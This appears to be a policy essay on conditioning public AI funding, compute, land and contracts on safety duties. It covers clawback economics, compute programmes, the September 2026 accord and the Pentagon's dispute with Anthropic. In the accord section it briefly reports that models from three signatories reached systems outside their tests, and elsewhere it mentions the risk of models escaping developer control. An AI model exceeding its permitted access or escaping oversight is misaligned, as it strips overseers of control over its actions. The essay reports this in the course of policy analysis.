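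In *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a claim for payment can be false because of what it leaves out, but only if the breached requirement was material, meaning that it mattered to the government's decision to pay. Labelling a requirement a condition of payment does not by itself make it material. Courts look at how the government behaves. If it pays a claim in full despite knowing of the breach, that is "very strong evidence" that the requirement was not material. Arnold & Porter's *After Escobar* (2017) compares this passage of the ruling to a "get out of jail free" card.

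In a later case, the security contractor Triple Canopy charged the government full price for guards at an airbase in Iraq who had failed the required marksmanship test, and it falsified their certificates. Zuckerman Law reports that the appeals court found that this was material, because knowing that the guards could not "shoot straight" would influence the government's decision to pay.

A funder that pays in full despite knowing that a developer missed a safety test gives that developer, and perhaps the next one, a defence. If the funder has a good reason to excuse the test, it should pay less or record why the case is exceptional. The certificate should also be specific enough to be easily disproved if it is false. It should state, for example, that a named team tested a named model for 30 days, rather than that the company "takes appropriate safety measures".

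A skipped test may cost the government nothing until there is an accident, so the two sides would argue about what loss the Act should triple. The Act also covers only claims for money or property, so it may not apply when a funder provides computing time.

Companies may resist broad certificates because a later administration can enforce them in unexpected ways. Under its Civil Rights Fraud Initiative, the Trump administration has used the False Claims Act to pursue recipients of federal money over alleged discrimination, and it reached its first settlement on that theory in 2026, according to Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

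Courts could also end private suits. Opponents argue that only the executive branch may enforce the government's claims. The Supreme Court declined to hear one such challenge in May 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. ex rel. Streck v. Eli Lilly & Co* (2026), and an appeals court rejected part of another in September. But Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) notes that the appeals court left two constitutional arguments open and that three Supreme Court justices have shown interest in whether private suits are constitutional. A funding agreement should therefore have its own penalties.

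### When breaking a condition pays

A company that cares only about money will obey a condition if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breach.

Suppose a government guarantee lowers a company's borrowing costs by $400 million a year for five years. The agreement requires a 30-day safety test before each release. The company could gain $500 million by skipping the test once and beating a rival to market. It thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the funder would find out.

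If the only penalty is loss of future support, the company has less to lose each year. At the start of year three it still expects $1.2 billion from the guarantee, so the expected penalty is half that, $600 million, and the company runs the test. A year later only $800 million remains, so the expected penalty falls to $400 million and the company does better by skipping the test. Clawback changes this because the company would also have to return the $1.2 billion it has already saved.

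| Start of year | Support still to come | Expected penalty: loss of future support | Expected penalty with clawback of past support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.0bn | $1.0bn | $1.0bn |
| 2 | $1.6bn | $800m | $1.0bn |
| 3 | $1.2bn | $600m | $1.0bn |
| 4 | $800m | $400m | $1.0bn |
| 5 | $400m | $200m | $1.0bn |

Without clawback, raising the chance of detection above 62.5 percent would make the condition bind in year four. In year five, the condition would not bind even if detection were certain, because the company has only $400 million left to lose. With clawback, the condition binds in every year as long as the chance of detection is above 25 percent.

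The calculation assumes that the funder always imposes the penalty once it finds a breach. If the company thinks the funder would do so only half the time, the $1 billion falls to $500 million, which no longer exceeds the gain. The calculation also leaves out reputation, conscience and the personal risk to whoever signs a false certificate. The personal risk is important because an executive can't treat a prison sentence as a business cost, the way a company can treat a fine. SIGTARP's convictions make the threat of prison believable for outright fraud.

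### Why funders rarely use large penalties

A large penalty may bankrupt the recipient. Suppose the guarantee in the example saves the company $400 million a year by lowering the interest rate on $10 billion of debt by four percentage points. If the company is financially weak, a demand for $1.2 billion could push it into default, and the government would then owe its lenders up to $10 billion. Because the company knows this, it will take the threat less seriously.

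Even a successful claim may be worth little once the company has failed. In May 2024 a lender settled allegations that it had inflated tens of thousands of pandemic payroll loans. It was already bankrupt, so the government got a claim of up to $120 million in the bankruptcy rather than a payment.

Officials also have their own reasons not to declare a breach. Declaring one amounts to admitting that they chose the wrong company or wrote the wrong terms. The Treasury's wish for repayment, for example, weakened TARP's pay limits, and the Commerce Department redefined completion rather than penalise Intel for its late factory. An all-or-nothing rule such as the CHIPS technology clawback may make officials more reluctant, because having to recover the whole award gives them good reason to decide that a doubtful case is not a breach.

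Recovery also takes so long that the officials who start a case seldom finish it, and a penalty imposed under the next administration does little to influence what a company decides now. Congress gave prosecutors ten years to bring charges over the SBA's pandemic loans, but most civil suits under the False Claims Act still have to start within six years.

### Penalties short of termination

If detection is good, smaller penalties can be enough, and they are easier to impose. In the example, the penalty must exceed $1 billion if the chance of detection is 50 percent, but only about $526 million if it is 95 percent. Having a monitor watch the tests can therefore deter breach about as well as doubling the penalty.

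The funder can also collect the penalty in advance. The agreement might require the company to put $200 million of its yearly savings into escrow, an account that a third party controls. The company would get the money back after five years without a breach. By the start of year four the account would hold $600 million. With a monitor in place, the expected loss from skipping the test would be $570 million, more than the gain, and the guarantee could continue. The funder would not have to collect cash from the company after a breach or bankrupt it. However, the company would get only half the benefit while the agreement runs, so it would accept fewer other conditions. The account would also be too small in the first years, when the funder would still have to rely on the threat of ending support.

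A simpler equivalent for grants and purchases is to hold back part of each payment until the company has shown that it complied. If the duties run for five years after a building opens, the funder should hold back the last instalment until they end.

The price of support can rise automatically for breaches that anyone can see, such as a late report or an unfinished test. Boeing's 2020 bonds had a similar term for credit downgrades. In the example, skipping the 30-day test is worth about $17 million a day, so a charge of $20 million for each missing day would remove the gain. Even after paying the charge, the company should still have to finish the test before the model goes back into use.

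Automatic charges also mean that officials decide whether to waive a penalty, rather than whether to impose one. If they do nothing, the company pays, whereas under an ordinary penalty clause it would not. An official who signs a waiver can be made to explain it. The rebates for late doses in AstraZeneca's settlement with the European Commission were a mild form of automatic charge.

A monitor helps only if it is independent of the company. Some demolition projects that used TARP money required an independent firm to check the air for asbestos. In late 2023 Michigan prosecutors charged one contractor with fraud after SIGTARP's investigators found that the supposedly independent monitor was an employee of the company removing the asbestos. The agreement should name the monitor, require it to disclose its ties to the recipient, and have it report directly to the funder.

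## What terms public compute and other AI support carry now

Most public support for AI in late 2026 carries no safety requirement that a monitor could check. Researchers who use public compute accept rules on passwords, lawful use and publication. Companies that get federal land, faster permits or tax relief accept even fewer conditions on the models they build. In January 2025 the United States planned to offer federal sites in return for security standards and government testing, but a new president revoked the plan six months later.

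Access policies can look stricter than they are because they mix several kinds of rule. Acceptable-use rules cover how people behave on a computer, ethics statements describe the research a funder hopes to see, and safety requirements cover the model itself. A student who lends a friend her password breaks an acceptable-use rule, but she may break no rule by training and publishing a model that helps people make dangerous viruses.

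### Public compute in the United States

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers time on government supercomputers, along with cloud credits and other help from more than 25 private partners. It began as a pilot in 2024 and had supported over 800 projects by September 2026, when the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a permanent operations centre for it. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) will run the centre and receive $35 million over five years.

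According to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, applications are open to researchers and teachers at US universities, non-profits and public agencies, and to startups and small businesses with federal grants. Reviewers decide on applications each month, and projects last 12 months. The call lists AI safety as a research topic, alongside cancer treatment and power grids. A team can get compute to study safety, but teams that train models are not asked to test them. Applicants to the first call, in 2024, were, however, asked to declare restrictions such as export-controlled software, according to the NAIRR Pilot.

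Users must also make their research products open, according to the NAIRR Pilot's 2026 slides. That suits most research, but requiring users to publish a model that could help attackers would work against safety unless the funder could waive the requirement.

ACCESS, a related NSF programme that allocates time on scientific computers, has more detailed rules. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) requires users to promise not to use the machines for financial gain or anything unlawful, and to report any suspected security breach immediately. The leader of each project vets its members. Anyone who breaks the rules may lose access, and ACCESS reports crimes to the authorities. The reporting duty resembles an incident-reporting requirement for AI, but it covers stolen passwords and misused accounts, so a team would not have to report that its model behaved dangerously in a test.

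Other American providers have similar terms. Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities, can suspend or end a user's access without notice. Under its *Appropriate Use Policy*, NLR, an Energy Department laboratory, refuses access to citizens of several countries, including Iran and North Korea. Its penalties for misuse grow with each incident. The penalty in its *Inappropriate Use Policy* for a third or later incident is a good model for a safety requirement: NLR suspends the user for at least a month, until the laboratory and the project's sponsor agree on a remedy.

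### Public compute in Britain

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) includes Isambard-AI, a machine in Bristol with 5,448 chips. According to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, every project must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. Small and medium-sized organisations could apply for up to 20,000 GPU-hours, to use within three months. (A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one GPU, the type of chip that trains most AI models.) *AIRR Innovator route UKRI guidance* describes a larger award, which offered 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours over six months to applicants who met a January 2026 deadline. A separate *Cloud access call* is open only to small and medium-sized British companies.

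Officials from the business department and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, aim to decide on some applications within two weeks. They ask whether the project is in scope, whether access would add value to it, and whether its compliance information raises concerns. The second question is a simple test of additionality, and few of the earlier rescue programmes included one. None of the three questions is directly about what the finished model could do.

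The British terms on security go further than NAIRR's published rules. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Access Terms* have a section on AI and national security and make users liable for anything people do through sub-accounts. The centre records the date each user accepts the terms, in case of a later dispute, according to its *Access Terms and Policies*.

Isambard users also accept UKRI's grant terms, set out in the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Schedule 1*. They must look into the risks of a project and its collaborations, and put a suitable safeguard in place for any risk they find before the affected work begins. This is close to a real safety requirement, but users do the checking themselves, so the rule requires no safeguard against a risk they overlook. They must also tell UKRI about any change of ownership that affects their eligibility.

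### Public compute in Europe and California

The European Union and its partner countries share supercomputers through a body called EuroHPC. Research projects get free access, and companies can take part if they commit to publishing their results (Nagar and Eaves, 2025, *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*). Anyone can check whether the results were published, and a team that wants more computing time next year has a reason to comply. EuroHPC's newer "AI factories" combine supercomputers with support for startups and industry. The EU planned to have 15 of them by 2026, with nine new supercomputers.

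The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 also proposed "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Their access terms will matter much more for safety, because a company could train a leading model on a machine of that size.

California has not settled the terms for its planned public compute. SB 53, a law the governor signed in September 2025, proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups and researchers. Nagar and Eaves point out that the law gave no specifics and only set up a commission to study the idea.

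These programmes are fairly typical. For *Mapping global approaches to public compute*, Davies and Vipra (2024) interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts and found that the most common conditions were open publication and particular licences. The conditions that governments attached or were exploring also included safety requirements, while profit sharing and equity were rarer. China's schemes included a registration requirement for large language models. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) recommended exploring conditions on access, mainly to stop private companies from capturing most of the benefit.

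### The federal land order of January 2025

The strongest safety terms in any of these programmes never took effect. On 14 January 2025, six days before he left office, President Biden signed an order to lease federal sites for frontier AI data centres. Its text, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), told the defence and energy departments to require several things of the companies, as far as the law and national security allowed:

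- following technical standards for cyber and physical security, including the protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- signing an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to support evaluations of models for national-security and other significant risks
- reporting who had invested in the site or the models, and excluding anyone the departments considered a security risk
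- working with the government on recurring assessments of what the models meant for national security.

The evaluation duty covered any model that a company developed, modified, ran or stored at the site. A company could not avoid it by training a model elsewhere and then running it on federal land, but it could avoid it for its most sensitive model by keeping that model off the site. The duty set no pass mark and did not require a company to finish testing before a release, so it would have given officials information but no power to block the release.

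The companies would have paid all the costs, including a market price for the land. The government was offering suitable sites and help with permits, and it hoped construction would begin within a year. That help may have been worth a lot to a developer that wanted to build quickly.

The departments were due to announce the winning companies by 30 June 2025. On 23 July President Trump revoked the order. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) objected to the order's "DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements". The order did require companies to match their electricity use with new clean power, hour by hour, and it favoured bidders with high labour standards. The revocation removed the security and evaluation terms along with the requirements that the new administration disliked. A separate order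 might have given those terms a better chance of surviving, and a statute would have been safer still, as the CHIPS awards suggest.

The replacement order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), offers more support and requires less in return. Data centre projects can qualify with at least $500 million of investment or more than 100 megawatts of new electricity demand. They may get loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives, purchase agreements, quicker environmental reviews and federal land. The order does not require anyone to test or secure a model. Leases on military land are subject to "security and force protection considerations", which protect the base rather than the public.

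### Tax relief, the Genesis Mission and purchasing

Under a 2025 tax law, American companies can deduct the full cost of equipment such as chips in the year they start using it. At the 21 percent rate, a profitable company that buys $10 billion of chips can reduce that year's federal tax by $2.1 billion. It would otherwise have taken the same deductions over several years, so it gains by paying tax later. As with the chip tax credit, officials have no chance to bargain. The tax authority checks that the purchase was real and has no reason to ask what the chips are for.

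President Trump began the Genesis Mission, a programme to bring AI into government science, by executive order in November 2025. The order told the Energy Department to set cybersecurity, data-handling and export-control standards for its outside partners. Those standards protect the government's data and computers, not people who might be harmed by a partner's model. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025) reports that 24 technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, met officials in December 2025. The government may need these companies as much as they need the government, since it wants to use their models.

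The government does attach a condition and a penalty when it buys AI, but the condition is political neutrality. A July 2025 order against "woke AI" directed agencies to include it in their contracts for language models. If an agency ends a contract because the company broke this term, the company must pay for removing the model.

In one case, the supplier wanted to change the terms. The Defense Department has been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February 2026 and has tried to label the company a "supply chain risk", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank, which opposes the administration, says the government acted against Anthropic for trying to negotiate its contract for classified systems. OpenAI signed a contract for similar work the next day. A large customer can pressure a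 developer, but it won't necessarily use that pressure for safety.

### How much leverage public compute gives

Suppose a frontier developer wants to train a model with 10^26 operations, which is a very large run. A modern chip can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so the run needs

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

The table shows how long that would take on different machines. It assumes that every chip works at the same speed and that the company has the whole machine to itself. The NAIRR figure is Nagar and Eaves's estimate of the programme's total capacity, which is spread over many computers.

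| Computing capacity | Chips | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, 2025 estimate | About 5,000 | 579 days |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 531 days |
| A planned EU gigafactory | About 100,000 | 29 days |
| Google chips available to Anthropic under a 2025 deal | Up to 1 million | 3 days |

The Google deal that Anthropic announced in October 2025 provides only part of Anthropic's computing supply. Anthropic also has agreements with Amazon, Nvidia and AMD and is building a team to design its own chips, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

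Frontier developers can also easily afford the run. It would cost about $208 million at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. Anthropic raised $30 billion in one funding round in February 2026, enough for more than 140 such runs. OpenAI could cover the cost by selling about 0.025% of its shares at its mid-2026 valuation.

At the same price, a year's use of the whole of Isambard-AI would be worth about $143 million to a developer, so the developer would give up no more than that to get it. In the earlier example of a company tempted to skip a safety test, each day of delay cost about $17 million. A year's use of the machine would therefore offset the cost of an eight- or nine-day delay, while every other British researcher would lose access for that year.

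A run one-tenth as large would take 53 days on Isambard-AI, which is feasible, and better algorithms keep making smaller runs more useful. But the developer could do it much faster on its own chips. Public compute would give a government significant leverage over a frontier developer only if private capacity became scarce, or if the government built computing facilities on the scale of the gigafactories.

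Land, power and permits are probably better bargaining tools, because a company can't simply buy a faster environmental review. But developers can build on private land or in other countries, which limits their leverage. A funder would have to estimate how many months its offer saves a particular project.

### Who does depend on public compute

Universities, by contrast, lack the money to buy enough chips or rent large numbers, Nagar and Eaves write. An award of 150,000 GPU-hours is about 0.2 percent of the large training run, but buying that much compute would cost a university $450,000 at the assumed price, and it is enough to run 34 chips for six months. Davies and Vipra's interviews suggest that even a modest number of GPUs can transform a small company's prospects. Startups often have a better alternative than universities, though, because some can raise private money.

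Public funders therefore have the most leverage over the recipients least able to build a frontier model, but that leverage is still worth using. An award of 150,000 GPU-hours provides about 2 × 10^23 operations, roughly two-thirds of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. A small team could use that to remove the safeguards from a powerful model someone else has published, or to train a specialised biology model. A funder could ask about such plans before it grants access, and most applicants would have nothing to declare. Applying a frontier developer's full testing programme to every university project would mostly waste researchers' time.

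### Voluntary government testing

Any condition attached to public support would also have to improve on what frontier developers already do without payment. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the AI Safety Institute) test early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

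An executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a more formal arrangement. It directed officials to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit, and it does not mention testing for biological risks or for whether a model might escape its developer's control.

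Officials completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. Nolan reports that it covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and present national-security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told him that officials had not clearly defined either term. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. During the review, the company would keep the model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access. If that account is right, the framework addresses internal use, which many proposals ignore.

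ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president in September to publish the White House AI framework. ARI, an advocacy group, had argued that rules to protect the public don't work if only technology companies can read them. Secrecy would also be a problem for anyone drafting a funding agreement, because a university or state government can't tell whether a testing clause would add anything to a framework it hasn't seen.

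The testing may not really be voluntary. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this, and the administration cleared a broad release in July. The Center for American Progress concludes that the government now runs an unofficial licensing system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes it in much the same way in Nolan's article.

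The government changed these release plans without paying anyone. Its leverage came from its power to block a product, just as its leverage in the US Steel deal came from its power to block the sale, and no likely grant of compute would have had the same effect. But companies don't know what standard they have to meet, and the pressure depends on who is in office. A funding agreement would be weaker but clearer, since both sides would know in advance what the test was and what would happen if the company failed it.

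### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The accord has four layers, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor to assess them, and have an independent board committee oversee it all. The accord creates no legal requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

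The accord had no dates until officials met the companies on 3 December. The deadlines in the table come from Stan (2026), *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*.

| Deadline | Commitment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How many people, and whether they can stop a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish |
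| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | How long the timetable may be |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Who decides whether the standards are good enough |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | What happens if the meeting doesn't take place |

The White House says the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That aim is useful after a year in which models from three of the signatories reached systems outside their tests, and it is specific enough for an auditor to investigate.

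But a company could keep every December promise without making any model safer. It could sign a contract with an auditor on 31 December, receive a critical report a year later and still have kept its promises. The auditor reports to the company's own board committee, and the accord sets no penalty if the committee does nothing.

If a funder paid one of the six companies to hire an auditor, the payment would achieve little or nothing extra, because the company had already promised to hire one. The funder would get more for its money by paying for a completed audit against a published standard, with the report going to both the funder and the board. Hiring an auditor might be a new step for a developer that has not signed the accord.

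## Choosing between funding conditions and binding law

The September accord has no legal force, and a funding agreement binds only a company that wants the support. Boeing avoided every loan condition in 2020 by borrowing elsewhere. Developers cannot opt out of a statute, but a legislature has to pass it first.

| | Funding condition | Binding law |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Companies that take the support | Every company the law defines as covered |
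| Speed | Weeks or months, if an agency already has the money and authority | Often years, including time to write detailed rules |
| Consent | The company must agree, so it can bargain | Not needed |
| Duration | Until the agreement ends, the company repays or the funder grants a waiver | Until the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down |
| Remedy | Withheld support and clawback | Fines, court orders and sometimes criminal charges |

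A funding condition can take effect sooner than a law but may cover fewer developers. Suppose there are five frontier developers, and a funder could require two of them to test for the next five years. That covers 2 × 5 = 10 developer-years. A law that takes three years to pass and then binds all five would also cover 5 × 2 = 10 developer-years in that period. If the law takes only two years to pass, it would cover 5 × 3 = 15. This comparison slightly overstates the value of the funding condition, because the developers that turn down the money may be the ones least willing to test.

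A company can agree to funding conditions that go further than what a legislature would impose on a whole industry, as five vaccine makers did when they let officials into their plants. It is also less likely to sue over terms it signed.

A legislature can use both funding conditions and binding law. Congress wrote the limits on foreign expansion into the CHIPS Act, so officials could not bargain them away, but the limits applied only to companies that took the money. The California law that proposed CalCompute also required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, whether or not they used public compute.

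### What an American agency may demand

An agency can attach only the conditions that its statute allows. The AIG litigation left open whether a power to lend includes a power to take shares, and chip companies questioned whether the Commerce Department could ask them to provide childcare. Relying on vague authority has also become riskier, because since 2024 the Supreme Court has required judges to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. An agency that wants to test models should therefore have a statute that explicitly authorizes testing.

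Even Congress can't attach every condition it likes. Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government may not use a benefit to make people give up a constitutional right, even if it had no duty to provide the benefit. The leading case on speech is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had required groups that accepted federal money to fight HIV/AIDS abroad to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some of the groups worked with sex workers and wanted to stay neutral. The Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that the requirement violated the First Amendment.

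The Court distinguished conditions that define what the government is paying for from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the funded programme. In 1991 it had allowed the government to bar abortion counselling in government-funded family-planning projects, because doctors could still offer the counselling separately. The AIDS groups had no such option, because an organisation can't oppose prostitution while spending public money and be neutral about it the rest of the time.

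Most AI safety duties concern what a developer does, so they should be fairly easy to defend. The table applies the Court's distinction to some likely examples. The results are predictions, because the case was about a pledge and not technical work.

| Duty in a funding agreement | Likely to survive? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Test a model trained on public compute before releasing it | Yes | It defines the funded project |
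| Secure the weights of all the company's models | Probably | It governs conduct, but the statute must let the funder reach unfunded work |
| Report dangerous incidents to the funder in confidence | Probably | The reports are factual and help the funder oversee the project |
| Publish risk assessments of models that got no support | Uncertain | It compels public statements outside the programme |
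| Keep unfunded safety research secret | Doubtful | It restricts speech that the funder did not pay for |
| Endorse AI regulation, or stop lobbying against it | No | It controls the company's opinions |

A funder can avoid most of the legal risk by requiring reports and tests rather than statements of belief. A clause requiring a developer to "affirm the importance of AI safety" would be the easiest to challenge and achieve the least.

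### Compulsory conditions in the European Union

European governments have less freedom to leave conditions out. EU treaty law generally bans aid that favours particular companies and affects trade between member states, unless the European Commission approves it or an exemption applies. The Commission can make approval depend on conditions, which national ministers can't waive. Germany's rescue of Lufthansa came with the limits on dividends and pay described earlier, and the airline also had to offer competitors take-off and landing slots at Frankfurt and Munich. If a company misuses its aid, the Commission can order the government to recover it with interest.

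Competitors can help enforce these rules. Ryanair and Condor sued over the Lufthansa rescue, and in 2023 an EU court annulled the Commission's approval, partly because the terms gave Lufthansa too little incentive to repay. American rivals of a rescued company rarely get the chance to challenge the rescue in court.

The compulsory conditions protect competition, so they wouldn't require a developer to test its models. The EU does that through an ordinary law, the AI Act, under which developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate and secure them and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

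### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Funders can also use their contracts to remove a developer's safeguards. The Defense Department tried to do this to Anthropic in 2026.

The facts come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024, and in July 2025 the department gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The ban was purely contractual, since Anthropic couldn't see how the department used the model and had no technical way to stop a banned use.

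In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what is needed for national defence. Anthropic refused on 26 February and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

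The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on unrelated work. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. That same day, the under secretary whose memo had justified the designation emailed the company about a draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

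Anthropic sued in two courts, because appeals under one of the laws go only to the federal appeals court in Washington.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, about an "adversary" who may sabotage a system | Supply chain law of 2018, about a risk from "any person" |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes, by 2–1 |
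| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted on the refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down, along with the wider bans | Designation upheld |

Judge Rita Lin in California accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers, but held that a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors went far beyond ending a contract. In her view, the government had used sovereign power to make an example of a critic. Federal law also bars agencies from imposing sanctions except "as authorized by law", and she found that eight civilian agencies had broken this rule by carrying out the president's order.

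The majority in Washington used a broader definition, holding that a company can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic can't access a model once the department has installed it, but it shapes through training the new versions that the department will want. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's fear that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks that the department considered authorised and necessary. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was about deception and sabotage and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced limits on how customers used its product.

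The different statutes explain much of the split, and the Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. But the two courts also disagree about why the government acted. Lin's account seems stronger for the wider bans, since protecting a weapons system doesn't require stopping a contractor from using Claude in its payroll office. The majority's account is more plausible for the department's own systems. A military buyer has reason to worry that a supplier may train the next version to refuse some of the military's orders, although the buyer could test that version before using it.

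Both rulings still stood in late November. The Pentagon could remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it on defence work. The California ruling blocked the government-wide ban and the wider boycott (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), arguing that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive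 in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute makes funding conditions look less dependable as a safety tool. An agency's leaders decide what its contracts require, and they can require a developer to allow "any lawful use" just as they can require it to test its models. A developer could also face contradictory requirements if a science agency gave it compute on condition that it keep a safeguard and the Pentagon then insisted on removing that safeguard. Only a statute could settle that conflict for both agencies. But Hegseth threatened to use a statute, the Defense Production Act, to override the safeguards in dispute, so a law helps only if Congress wants the safeguards.

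The case may also make companies warier of public money. If a supplier can lose billions of dollars in other business by refusing a new term, a cautious developer has a reason not to become a supplier.

### The debate over rescuing AI companies

A funder would have far more leverage over a frontier developer that was about to run out of money. Nobody has proposed a TARP for AI, but people have argued about one since November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government could provide a "backstop" for AI infrastructure. A federal guarantee would let data centre builders borrow at lower interest rates, because taxpayers would repay the lenders if the builders couldn't. After a public outcry, Friar withdrew the remark and said OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, promised "no federal bailout for AI" and said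 that if one developer failed, others would take its place.

About a week earlier, however, OpenAI had asked the administration to extend the 35 percent chip tax credit to AI data centres. That would subsidise construction rather than rescue a company, but the two can be hard to tell apart. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that a bailout has already begun. It counts tax relief, government investment in AI companies, export promotion and a $1 billion federal loan to restart a nuclear plant that will power Microsoft's data centres. But the research group defines a bailout as support to prevent a collapse, and Microsoft was not collapsing. Its list is better evidence that the government already provides several kinds of support to which it could attach conditions.

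The AI Now Institute wants to repeal much of this support and attach strict terms to the rest. Its *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* proposes automatic clawback in proportion to the breach, independent checks instead of self-certification, and limits that cover a parent company and all its affiliates. These would fix several weaknesses in TARP and the CHIPS awards. But the duties concern electricity, water, jobs, buybacks and executive pay, which AI Now would cap at $5 million, and none requires a developer to test or secure a model. A company with other sources of money would also probably turn down support that came with all these terms, as Boeing did with a shorter list.

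Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* opposes any rescue. The institute, which campaigns against monopolies, argues that the industry is neither strategically important nor vital to the economy, that its failure would not spread as a bank's does, and that the government could deal with the damage in other ways. It treats Friar's remark and a later post by Sacks as early hints of a request for help. Weeks after ruling out a bailout, Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth and that a reversal would risk a recession. The post doesn't mention a rescue, but it makes the argument that people would use for one.

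The institute's own figures suggest that a crash would be serious. In March 2026 eight American technology companies made up 36 percent of the S&P 500's value, and the US stock market was worth more than twice the country's annual output. These numbers make it harder to believe that a president would do nothing, but they don't justify saving any particular company, since the government could support households and sound lenders instead.

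Writing in The American Prospect, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) make a political case to Democrats in *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment*. They think President Obama's party was hurt politically for years by appearing to rescue bankers and hold nobody accountable, and that Democrats could win a lasting majority by refusing to bail out the AI industry. They may be right about the politics, but their argument would apply equally to a rescue that was worth its cost.

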